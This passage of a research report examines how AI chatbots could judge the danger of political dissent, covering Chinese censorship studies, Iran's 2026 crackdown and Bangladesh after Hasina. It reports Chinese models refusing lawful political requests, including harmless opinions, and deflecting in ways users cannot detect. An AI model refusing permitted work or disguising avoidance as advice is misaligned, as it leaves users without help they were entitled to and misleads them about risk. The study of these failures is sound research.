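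People abroad can also face charges that affect them only if they return. In July 2026, Thai authorities charged Pavin Chachavalpongpun, a Thai academic who lives in exile, after investigating a post in the Facebook group "Royalist Marketplace". Police had arrested another person in Chiang Mai, in the north, over the same post and taken them to Phatthalung, in the far south, to face proceedings. A model should therefore ask users abroad about their nationality and travel plans before it applies the Thai figures.

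Foreign critics who never mention a ruler can still face charges under other laws. In November 2025, Thai prosecutors indicted Murray Hunter, an Australian journalist living in Thailand, for ordinary criminal defamation over four articles about the Malaysian government. He faces up to eight years in prison.

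## China: which kinds of dissent are punished

China has no count of people punished for dissent comparable to the number Turkey's justice ministry publishes of people charged with insulting the president. Researchers therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence from posts that censors delete and protests that people manage to film. Both sources suggest that the authorities react more strongly to people who organise than to people who complain. Neither shows how likely a particular critic or protester is to be arrested.

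### What the censors delete

The best-known evidence comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. They were testing two theories. The first is that censors remove posts that criticize the state, its leaders or its policies. The second, the theory of collective action potential, is that censors remove posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whether the posts praise or attack the state.

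The test relied on 87 bursts, when the number of posts on a topic suddenly jumped. The researchers identified the event behind each burst and calculated

censorship magnitude = share of posts deleted during the burst – share deleted at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, –1 for government policies and –4 for other news. Even scathing criticism of leaders did not make deletion more likely. One of the most heavily censored events was not political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, crowds in Zhejiang province went out to buy iodised salt because of a false rumour that it protects against radiation.

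An experiment supported the theory. Assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, randomly assigning post types to accounts, according to the Policy Design and Evaluation Lab's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* that censors removed posts about collective action even when the posts supported the government.

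*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) argues for a more conservative version of the theory's claim about criticism. It points out that many posts in the 2013 study coincided with campaigns in which the state asked the public to comment on its proposals. Censors might leave up criticism that the government requested and still remove unsolicited criticism.

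The censors' priorities may also have changed since 2011, which was before Xi Jinping became leader. In February 2026 the internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026). That instruction could cover complaints that have no chance of starting a protest.

Even among posts about protests, the chance of deletion seems to depend on the subject. The previous issue of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) examined 2,970 such posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from the second half of 2025. Censors had deleted two-thirds of them by January. They had deleted 80% of posts about protests by people petitioning the government and 75% of those about protests by victims of injury and their families. Freedom House suggests that these cases are more likely to involve official wrongdoing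 or hardship that makes the public angry. If so, blaming officials does raise the chance of deletion, at least for posts about protests.

### Deleted posts and imprisoned authors

King and colleagues measured deletions and did not study arrests of bloggers or threats against them. Censors removed about 13% of all posts, which would be nearly 480,000 of the 3.7 million in the main sample. Nobody suggests that police arrested anywhere near that many people, so a model that treated deletion as a sign of likely arrest would greatly overstate the danger.

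Censors often leave criticism online, but critics can still be prosecuted for it. In January 2026 a court in Hunan province sentenced Cheng Xiaofeng, a police officer turned activist, to three and a half years in prison for "picking quarrels". Police had detained him in 2024, reportedly over his online speech and his support for other activists, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China jails three for “picking quarrels” in ongoing assault on free expression* (2026). He had also applied to hold a public protest in 2021, so his case doesn't show what happens to someone who only posts online. Prosecutors sometimes instead charge online critics with inciting subversion, a state security offence. A court sentenced Ge Jueping to four and a half years for it in 2020, according to Dui Hua's *Varying punishment for online dissent*.

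Counts of such cases are only minimums. Quartz's *A web sleuth in China tracks how acts of speech get punished* reports that a volunteer surnamed Wang had collected nearly 2,000 punished acts of speech from news reports and court records by 2021, and that most punishments go unnoticed. Freedom House reported that published verdicts began to disappear from court databases that same year, so a later fall in known cases could mean that fewer verdicts were public. Wang's total also doesn't show what share of such speech is punished.

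### Protests on record

The China Dissent Monitor is the only public database of protests in China, according to Freedom House's *Amid the Chinese Communist Party’s Authoritarian Rule*. Its researchers search news reports, Chinese social media and material from civil society groups, partly with a machine-learning tool. They recorded 15,820 acts of dissent between June 2022 and June 2026, mostly public protests. They recorded 5,343 in 2025, 44% more than in 2024.

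Most of these protests concern money or property. Of the 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36%, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners' most common complaint was about their building management companies, often over fees. Workers led 54% of events in the last quarter of 2025, when many demanded unpaid wages before the Lunar New Year.

The two issues give repression rates for two groups.

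| Protests by | Period | Share with documented repression |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2023 | 13% |
| Workers | 2024 and 2025 | at least 25% |
| Small business owners | June 2022 to December 2024 | 39% |
| Small business owners | January 2025 to June 2026 | 48% |

These figures cover more than arrests. For small businesses, repression includes any police response, arrests, and violence by officials or anyone else. The figures are also shares of protests, not protesters, so one participant's risk could be much lower.

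The apparent rise for small businesses could be chance. Freedom House's half-yearly counts imply about 135 events in the earlier period and 223 in the later one. With so few events, a nine-point difference would appear about 10% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the workers' rate, which roughly doubled over many more protests, though the researchers may have become better at finding evidence of repression.

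### Repression that nobody recorded

Freedom House found no evidence of repression at most workers' protests. Some may not have been repressed, but at others the video may have ended before the police came, or officers may have visited the organisers at home later. Censors also disproportionately delete evidence of repression. They removed 81% of Douyin posts showing violence against protesters and 78% of those showing detentions, compared with two-thirds of all protest posts.

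Suppose police repress 25% of protests, each protest produces one post, and censors delete 80% of the posts that show repression and 65% of the rest. The share of surviving posts that show repression would be

(0.25 × 0.20) ÷ (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.35) = 16%

Someone who searched after the deletions would therefore underestimate the rate by more than a third. Freedom House reduces this problem by saving posts quickly, but it can't measure how many disappear before its staff find them. In the three cases that King and colleagues timed, censors made most of their deletions within 24 hours. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because more people may film and share a violent crackdown.

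*Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) reports that searches of Chinese social media and newspapers found almost nothing about the White Paper movement, the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions. AI companies that collect Chinese web text months after such protests would mostly get what the censors left, so a model would have to learn about the protests, and the arrests that followed, mainly from sources outside China's controlled media.

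Even the trend in protests is hard to measure. Freedom House recorded 45% fewer events in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but it attributes much of the fall to the censorship campaign that began in February. It estimates that protest posts on Douyin fell by half. A chatbot would probably be wrong to cite the lower count as evidence that China is calmer.

### Wage protests and calls for political change

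A worker who demands unpaid wages usually wants money from a company, and officials can end the dispute by making the company pay. They cannot settle a demand that the Communist Party give up power in this way. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) concludes that the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. The 25% repression rate for workers' protests is therefore a poor guide to the danger of calling for political change. That danger is probably much greater, but few people take the risk openly, so there are too few cases to calculate a reliable rate.

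A protest can also become political within hours. In August 2025, hundreds of people gathered at the government building in Jiangyou, Sichuan, because they thought officials had responded too weakly to the bullying of a teenage girl. Police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". A harsher crackdown followed. In June 2026, residents of Chongqing protested about a man who had abused and killed cats and dogs. Police detained some participants on the first day, which brought out more people, and the authorities broke up the protest on the fourth morning.

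Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to a person or, in Chongqing, to animals. The danger of joining the protest in Jiangyou changed between the first afternoon and that night, so a chatbot asked whether it was safe to join would have needed to change its answer. A model that judged the danger only by the original complaint would have missed this change.

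### What models refuse to help with

The experiment by Liu and colleagues, which sent the same political requests to ten models and changed the setting, shows whether models make similar distinctions. Every request was for help with something lawful and nonviolent. The researchers varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. With 18 topics and three settings, that makes

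18 topics × 2 kinds of activity × 2 political positions × 3 settings = 216 requests.

The table gives refusal rates in English for three groups of models. The Chinese group is Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American group is GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The third group is two small models with downloadable weights, one Chinese and one American.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
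|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

In one example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, Kimi refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals fit the theory of collective action potential fairly well. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government but only 42% of requests to express an opinion against it. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points and opposing the government raised it by 15. Part of the organising effect may be unrelated to politics, because the models also refused non-political organising tasks more often, by 8 points.

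Even so, 42% is a high refusal rate for opinions that nobody was using to organise anything. It is an average across the three settings, so the rate for China alone was probably higher. Even if the Chinese models refused every such request about China, they must have refused at least one in eight about foreign and fictional governments. They could usually tell opinion from organising. In a separate test in Chinese, the three models that classified every request were right about 95% of the critical opinions, labelling them as not mobilising anyone.

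American models were also more cautious about China. The published averages and regression results imply that they refused about 45% of requests to organise people there, including roughly two-thirds of those opposing the government and a quarter of those supporting it. They refused almost no requests to express an opinion about China, and almost no requests of any kind about other places.

Users who write in Chinese may find the restrictions harder to notice. The Chinese models' extra caution about organising was about the same in both languages, but they deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for instance by recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that they gave little help. A user could mistake such an answer for ordinary advice and not learn that the model had avoided the request, or whether the plan was dangerous.

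### State media and the language of the question

Censorship removes text that models could have learned from, while state media adds text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the *Nature* study that found ChatGPT describing China's political system differently in English and Chinese. It also searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, around 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

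The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.

Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared languages instead. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and English, and nine people rated the translated answers without knowing the original language. The raters chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to the government 75% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same pattern when an AI model judged the answers. In a test of 37 countries,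 models were also more favourable to governments with less press freedom when the question was in the country's own language. That result is only a correlation, since languages differ in many other ways.

None of these questions was about the danger of dissent. A model that describes the government more favourably in Chinese might understate the risk of arrest, which would mislead the people most at risk. But state media also publicises laws and punishments, so a model trained on it could give more warnings.

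### Real danger or state restrictions

Organising people in China is probably more dangerous than expressing an opinion, and censors target it too, so the refusals alone can't show whether a model is responding to the danger or repeating the state's restrictions. Refusals to help with pro-government rallies can't show this either, because police may also break up a rally that the party didn't arrange.

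State restrictions explain much of what the Chinese models do better than concern for the user's safety does. Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and a company that fears penalties has a reason to block too much. Concern for the user's safety doesn't explain why the models refused some harmless opinions about foreign or fictional governments. General caution left over from safety training could explain those refusals, but not the large gap between China and everywhere else.

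DeepSeek's advice on protests also suggests favouritism towards China rather than concern about danger to the user. When the Oversight Board asked whether there were good reasons to protest, both DeepSeek models always answered no for Chinese authorities. But DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered yes for Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king, and only 2% of its opinions about Turkey favoured the authorities. All three countries punish criticism, so a model that advised against protest because of the danger should have been more cautious about them. R1 also declined to write a flyer about China, partly because it could "incite discord", which is a concern about public order rather than the user. Favouritism towards China isn't the whole explanation, though, because both models also gave mostly favourable answers about Cambodia.

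The American models' refusals fit better with concern about danger. These models refused almost only requests about organising in China, mostly against the government. They could still have learned the state's restrictions from their training text. They also almost never refused requests involving opinions, but that doesn't show that they warned users who might be jailed for expressing one.

The most revealing test would be to ask a model about the danger itself, for example "What happened to the people police detained in Jiangyou?" or "How often do police detain people who organise petitions?" A model whose warnings serve the user's safety should answer as well as the evidence allows, while one that follows the censors' priorities would probably refuse or deflect, because posts about detentions are among those censors delete most often.

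Researchers could also ask for help with a wage protest, a dispute over building fees and a call for the party to give up power, keeping the crowd size and city the same. Warnings based on danger should be much stronger for the third, whereas a rule against organising would produce similar refusals for all three. If a model's weights are public, researchers could run it both on their own computers and through the developer's service to help locate the restriction. If only the service refused, the cause would probably be a filter or instruction added by the company, not something the model learned about China.

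## Iran and Bangladesh: when the danger changes faster than the model

A model with no restrictions on political topics can still give bad advice if its information is out of date. In Iran, protesting became far more dangerous within a single day in January 2026. In Bangladesh, criticising the government has become safer since an uprising removed the prime minister in August 2024. A model that relied on older text could understate the danger in Iran and overstate it in Bangladesh.

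### Twelve days of protest, then mass killings

The Iranian protests began in Tehran on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and soon turned against the government. They peaked on 8 January, according to Iran Human Rights' *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests*. The authorities cut off the internet that day, and over two nights security forces killed thousands of people.

The table shows what monitors could report at each stage. The first three rows come from Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, in *Iran Protests* (2026), *Day 12 of Iran Protests* (2026) and *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026). The last two come from HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists. The 28 January figures appear in the British government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), which does not name the agency, and the February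 figures appear in HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026).

| Date of report | Deaths | Arrests | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 27 | over 1,000 | Iran Human Rights |
| 8 January | 45 | over 2,000 | Iran Human Rights |
| 14 January | 3,428 | – | Iran Human Rights |
| 28 January | 6,221 | 42,324 | HRANA |
| February | 7,007 | 53,777 | HRANA |

Iran Human Rights counts only protesters, while HRANA's totals include bystanders and security forces, but the jump in the third row is real. In the first twelve days, just under four protesters died per day. Health ministry sources told Iran Human Rights of at least 3,379 registered protester deaths between 8 and 12 January, or about 676 a day. That is 180 times the earlier rate, but the crowds had also grown, so the risk to each protester rose by less.

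### Who counted the dead

The government's figure is the lowest. On 21 January, the Interior Ministry and a foundation that serves the families of people killed in wars announced 3,117 deaths (De Ruiter, 2026, *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*). The total includes members of the security forces. Officials later published a list that grew to 3,038 names, according to *A Name-Based Reckoning* by NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group.

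HRANA counts only deaths it can corroborate, so its figure is a deliberate minimum. The 7,007 deaths consist of 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians, and 207 members of the military and government forces. HRANA had another 11,744 cases under review in February, down from 17,091 on 28 January. Its confirmed total rose by only 786 in between, so at least 4,500 cases left the review list without being confirmed, perhaps because they were duplicates. Some of the remaining cases may therefore never be confirmed either.

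The highest estimates come from hospital records, unpublished documents and extrapolation. Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad, put the toll at 12,000 or more in mid-January after reviewing sources and medical data. Within two weeks it had raised this to more than 36,500, according to *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Amir Parasta, a German-Iranian surgeon, gave *Time* magazine a count of 30,304 deaths from hospital records for 8 and 9 January alone. A network of doctors also reached a figure of more than 30,000 by estimating that officials had registered less than a tenth of the deaths. That figure depends heavily on the fraction, and would fall to about 15,600 if officials had registered a fifth.

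The shutdown, which lasted 20 days according to Vesteinsson, made all of these figures hard to check, as Salari (2026) notes in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*. Iran Human Rights (2026) said it stopped publishing daily figures on 19 January because it could no longer meet its standard of at least two independent sources for each death. Hospital records have gaps too. A UN fact-finding mission found that security forces had beaten and arrested wounded protesters in health facilities, which discouraged others from seeking treatment, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Some people may have died at home and never appeared in hospital records.

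HRANA's count is the best-supported minimum, and the true toll is probably higher. A figure above 30,000 is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The risk to each protester

Both available estimates of the crowd are weak. Iran International's *At least 1.5 million people took to Tehran streets on January 8* (2026) quotes an unnamed European diplomat who put nationwide participation on 8 and 9 January at 5 million or more. The diplomat's figure for cities outside Tehran is especially doubtful because all the embassies are in the capital.

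The higher estimate comes from a June survey of 31,450 people in Iran, published in *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026). About 25% said they had joined the January protests, which would be 14 million people. The survey reached respondents through VPN tools, which people use to get around censorship, so it may overrepresent opponents of the government despite the weighting. But another 25% declined to answer, and some of them may have been afraid to admit taking part. The 14 million also includes people who joined only briefly or in small local protests.

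The table combines the two crowd figures with three death tolls. The middle row uses HRANA's count of protesters and children.

| Deaths | If 5 million took part | If 14 million took part |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 (government) | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 6,724 (HRANA) | 1 in 740 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 30,000 (higher estimates) | 1 in 170 | 1 in 470 |

The highest estimate of the risk is 27 times the lowest. But even the lowest, 1 in 4,500, is about 30 times the risk of *arrest* at the American No Kings marches in October 2025, so a model could give a clear warning whichever estimate is right.

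The average also hides differences between the two nights. According to the diplomat, the crowd in Tehran fell from 1.5 million on 8 January to at most half a million on 9 January, when security forces often began shooting as people assembled. If equal numbers of people died there each night, the risk of being killed was at least three times as high on the second.

The arrest figures disagree even more than the death tolls. HRANA's count of 53,777 arrests would put a marcher's risk of arrest between 1 in 93 and 1 in 260 if everyone arrested had marched. HRANA thinks the true number is probably higher because of the shutdowns (*A Statistical Overview of Human Rights Violations in Iran*, 2026). In September, Iran's police chief put the number at 6,000 so far (The Express Tribune, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). The UN mission's finding of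 tens of thousands of arbitrary detentions fits HRANA's figure much better. By HRANA's counts, one protester died for every eight people arrested, so a model that warned only about arrest would have left out the worst danger.

### What the 2019 protests could have taught a model

Iranian security forces had fired on large crowds before. In November 2019 they killed at least 304 people during five days of fuel-price protests, according to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2020). The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw gives the government's count and the highest media estimate. Each row below compares figures from similar kinds of sources.

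| Kind of estimate | November 2019 | 2025–26 protests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 200–225 | 3,117 | 14 to 16 times |
| Deaths documented by a rights group | 304 | 6,724 | 22 times |
| High estimate | about 1,500 | about 30,000 | 20 times |

The death tolls for each wave are very uncertain, but the increase is similar across types of source. A model that predicted a crackdown on the scale of 2019 would have forecast roughly a twentieth of the deaths that occurred.

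The risk per protester may not have risen. Daragahi (2019) reports in *Iran admits 200,000 took part in recent anti-government protests, 731 banks torched* that Iran's interior minister put the 2019 crowd at up to 200,000. If 200,000 people took part, the risk of death in 2019 was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 130, which overlaps with the range for 2026. But the minister may have understated the crowd. If a million people took part, Amnesty's death count would imply a risk of 1 in 3,300, and the 2026 protests would look more dangerous than those in 2019.

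The question can't be settled from the 2022 protests without a reliable figure for crowd size. Security forces killed hundreds that year, and Amnesty found the "same hallmarks" in this year's crackdown but on an even wider scale, according to AFP's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026).

A model that remembered 2019 could therefore have given a better warning on 7 January than one that knew only the current death toll. Suppose it had put the chance of mass shootings at the next protest at 10%, with a risk of death of 1 in 740 if they happened and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. The overall risk would be

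0.1 × 1/740 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1 in 7,000

That is 14 times the risk on a quiet day, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case. The thousands of deaths that followed don't prove that 10% was too low, because they all resulted from the same crackdown and so count as closer to one event than to thousands when testing a forecast. Testing whether such forecasts are calibrated would take many protest waves, including ones where security forces never opened fire.

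### Punishment for posts

People who stayed off the streets were not safe either. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities imprisoned around 50,000 people, including some who had only criticised them or supported the protesters on social media. Iranian courts have also imposed long prison terms, and sometimes death sentences, for critical posts, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026). In October the Center for Human Rights in Iran reported that a 23-year-old student had been sentenced to death over a post, in an item alongside its *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urgently Calls on Iran to Immediately Halt Executions* (2026).

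These cases show how severe the punishment can be, but nobody has separated arrests for posts from other arrests or counted how many people posted. The shutdown also kept most people offline for much of January, so posts from that month are a poor basis for estimating the risk at other times.

The danger continued long after the crowds had gone, so a death toll for January would understate it. By September the authorities had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests, and more than 70 people faced imminent execution, according to the UN mission.

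### Bangladesh after Sheikh Hasina

In July 2024, student protests in Bangladesh over quotas for government jobs grew into an uprising against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. Security forces fired on the crowds, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. Hasina's government had routinely cut off the internet during protests and opposition rallies, and it did so again before she fell from power in August.

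Since then Bangladesh has made the largest gains in Freedom House's index of online freedom two years in a row. Vesteinsson reports that the country had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. The interim government reportedly also banned shutdowns by law, though it hasn't published the final text. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, long in opposition, won the February 2026 election and took over from the interim government.

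A model trained mainly on text about Hasina's rule might still warn people against criticising her or her party, the Awami League. That warning would now be out of date, and some of the danger now falls on people seen as favouring the party. The interim government banned the Awami League from the election. As of May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges, mostly because the authorities considered their coverage of the uprising too favourable to the party.

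Some of the danger comes from people outside the government. In December 2025, mobs burned down the offices of the country's two leading independent news outlets, *Prothom Alo* and *The Daily Star*, after online rumours accused them of pro-India sentiment, which many people treat as support for Hasina. A model that weakened all its warnings about Bangladesh would become more accurate for many critics of Hasina but less accurate for her supporters and for journalists seen as such.

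The index covers censorship and shutdowns as well as arrests, so Bangladesh's gains don't show how far the risk of arrest has fallen. They also don't mean that Bangladesh is now among the freest countries.

The Gambia suggests how long such changes can take. Its repressive leader Yahya Jammeh lost power almost a decade ago, but bloggers and online journalists still occasionally reported arrests or violence in recent years. None reported any in the twelve months to May 2026. A model could reasonably remain somewhat cautious for years after a ruler falls.

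### Why models and their sources fall behind

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and knows about later events only if it can look them up. Even a model with a recent cutoff may have learned mostly from text written before a political change. Hasina governed Bangladesh from January 2009 to August 2024. If the web contained the same amount of text about the country's politics for every month since she took office, only about 6% of that text would date from the year after her fall for a model with an August 2025 cutoff. Recent events may get more coverage than that, but there could still be more text from before her fall.

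The indices that might correct a model are also slow to update. *Freedom in the World 2026* covers 2025, so it includes only the first four days of Iran's protests. The January killings won't affect the ratings until the 2027 edition. Even then, Iran's category won't change, because Freedom House has rated the country "not free" for nearly four decades, both in quiet months and during massacres.

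An annual score can also combine opposite conditions. *Freedom on the Net* covers June to May, so its 2025 edition included both the shootings and internet shutdown of July 2024 and the reforms that followed. Bangladesh's score rose in that edition, but this would not have helped someone decide whether to march in Dhaka in July 2024.

Counts of events appear sooner but keep changing. On 23 January the UN mission's chair cited reports of more than 24,000 arrests in Iran, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026). Five days later HRANA's count was 42,324, and it eventually passed 53,000. News sites widely copy early figures and seldom correct them, so a model may encounter the outdated number more often than the revised one.

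Web search helps only if somebody has published reliable information. A model that searched on the afternoon of 8 January would have found reports of about 45 deaths, a count that was accurate but no help in predicting what happened that night. Two weeks later it could have found death tolls of both 3,117 and more than 20,000. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000* describes the doctors' reports behind the higher figure. By then, most people in Iran couldn't reach a foreign chatbot. For them, a useful warning had to come before the shutdown, when the evidence of danger was mostly historical.

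Two tests of country ratings, one by Denney and DiGiuseppe and one by Songhori, suggest that models track change poorly. Neither included requests for advice, so they don't show whether a chatbot would have warned a protester in Tehran or alarmed a blogger in Dhaka. But a model's errors will probably be largest where conditions have recently changed.

### Putting a date on the warning

A warning can't prevent conditions from changing, but it can tell users how old its evidence is. It should give the period that the figures cover, a range where sources disagree, and any sign that would make the estimate invalid. Protests resumed in Iran in November 2026, and a model could tell someone thinking of joining one:

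> You could be killed. In January 2026, security forces killed at least 6,700 protesters and perhaps more than 30,000. Millions of people took part, so the risk was between 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 170. They also arrested tens of thousands of people. These figures cover December 2025 to February 2026, and I don't have a reliable count for the current protests. In January the danger rose within hours, so a few calm days don't mean the next protest will be safe. An internet shutdown would be a serious warning sign, and you might not be able to reach me once it started.

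For Bangladesh, an AI should first find out whom the user wants to criticise or support. It could tell someone who wants to post against Hasina that conditions have improved greatly since August 2024, but it should tell someone who wants to defend her about the charges against journalists and the mob attacks. In both cases, it should mention that Freedom House's latest assessment ends in May 2026, only about three months after the election.

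## What inflated and missing warnings cost

An error in a warning does harm only if it changes what someone does. If a chatbot exaggerates the danger of a march, the exaggeration harms people who would have accepted the real risk but stay home because of the warning. It doesn't harm people who would have stayed home or gone regardless.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose marching is worth *V* to someone, an arrest would cost them *H* in the same units, and the probability of arrest is *p*. They do better by marching if

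*V* > *p* × *H*

Dividing both sides by *H* shows that the highest risk worth taking is *V*/*H*. For someone who thinks an arrest would be 100 times as bad as marching is good, marching is worth a risk of up to 1%. Few people make this calculation, but it can be used to work out whom a wrong estimate hurts.

Suppose the true risk of joining a march is 0.5% and a chatbot estimates it at 5%. The error changes the decision only for people whose highest acceptable risk is between 0.5% and 5%. They stay at home, although they would have accepted the true risk. If the true risk is 5% and the chatbot estimates it at 0.5%, the same people march and run a risk they would have refused.

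Exaggerating the penalty has a similar effect. If a warning mentions five years in prison when most people spend a night in custody, it raises *H* and so lowers the risk that seems worth taking.

Many people could also march but take precautions, such as leaving before dark or keeping away from the police line. A precaution that halves the risk of arrest is worth taking whenever its downside is smaller than half of *p* × *H*. Someone who thinks *p* is almost zero won't bother, so a missing warning can hurt even people who were right to march.

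### The argument for caution

There is a serious argument for making models err towards caution. Nobody can undo a death or give back years in prison, and a model usually knows little about the user. They may not mention that they are a foreign citizen, have a previous conviction or plan to stand at the front of a protest.

The rule above shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose marching is worth 1 unit to someone and they would lose 1,000 units if arrested, so their limit is a 0.1% chance of arrest. The model can't determine whether they belong to a low-risk group, with a 0.02% chance of arrest, or a high-risk group, with a 5% chance. If they are in the low-risk group and stay at home, they lose 1 – 0.2 = 0.8 units on average. If they are in the high-risk group and march, they lose 50 – 1 = 49 units on average, about 60 times as much. Staying at home is therefore the better choice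 if the chance that they are in the high-risk group is above 1.6%.

The severity of a harm doesn't justify exaggerating its probability. Suppose a user's risk is either 0.02% or 5%, depending on citizenship, and there is a 10% chance that the user is in the high-risk group. The average risk is about 0.5%, which already accounts for the model's uncertainty. If the model raised the figure to 5% to be safe, it would count the severity of the harm twice, because the user will weigh it again when deciding. Often the model can do better by asking a question, such as one about citizenship, that the user can answer in a word.

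The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to wait when little is lost by waiting. Someone who skips this month's march can join the next one, perhaps knowing more about how the police behave. This argument is weaker when the opportunity won't return, as with a protest before an election or a deportation.

People who stay silent also give up benefits, both for themselves and for others. If a march wins higher pensions, pensioners who stayed at home benefit too. Suppose marching brings 1 unit of benefit to the marcher and 3 units to everyone else, and the marcher's expected harm is 2 units. The total benefit exceeds the harm, but the marcher does better by staying at home. Even accurate warnings can therefore leave too few people willing to protest, and inflated warnings make the shortage worse.

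None of this would justify understating the danger. The marcher is the one who risks jail, so false reassurance from a model would sacrifice the marcher for the pensioners without the marcher's consent. Others can be harmed too, for example if police question the marcher's relatives. A good warning would mention this where it is a real possibility and let the user decide how much it matters.

### Giving up something legal

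People sometimes avoid a lawful activity even when punishment is very unlikely. In June 2013, news reports revealed extensive internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, then fell by 19%. They had averaged about 2.78 million a month from January 2012 until the reports, and averaged 2.25 million from then until August 2014.

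A simple comparison of averages ignores existing trends, which a regression can account for. Leaving out the article on Hamas also helps, because its views soared during fighting in Gaza in 2012 and 2014. The regression without that article estimates that views dropped by about 24% immediately after the disclosures. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, then shrank by about 26,000 a month.

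Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so part of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism. A comparison with related articles gives stronger evidence. After a correction for similarities between neighbouring months, the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns lost about 25% of their views. Articles about security agencies lost about 7%, which is small enough to be chance.

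The disclosures may not explain the whole difference. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably made more people read about terrorism that spring, which would exaggerate the fall in June.

It is also unclear whether readers feared punishment. In a survey, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They were less worried about getting into trouble for reading the articles, so some people may just dislike being watched. If so, telling people that the risk of arrest is tiny wouldn't bring all the readers back.

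### Fear, anger and cautionary tales

Fear can reduce dissent even when the facts stay the same. In *The Psychology of State Repression*, Young (2018) ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. A randomly chosen group did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the rest did a neutral one. The frightened group was much less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in a test of actual behaviour. It was also more pessimistic about the risks and benefits of dissent, and less willing to take risks in general.

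These effects can reinforce each other. Suppose someone thinks the risk of arrest at a march is 0.5% and would accept up to 1%. If fear raises their estimate to 0.8% and lowers their limit to 0.6%, they will stay home, although they would still have marched after either change alone.

An accurate warning in frightening language could therefore deter more people than the same figure stated calmly. This is an inference, because Young's participants did an exercise rather than read a chatbot's advice. A calm tone also isn't always better. Someone at real risk of being shot has good reason to be afraid, and they might not take a warning seriously if it sounded routine.

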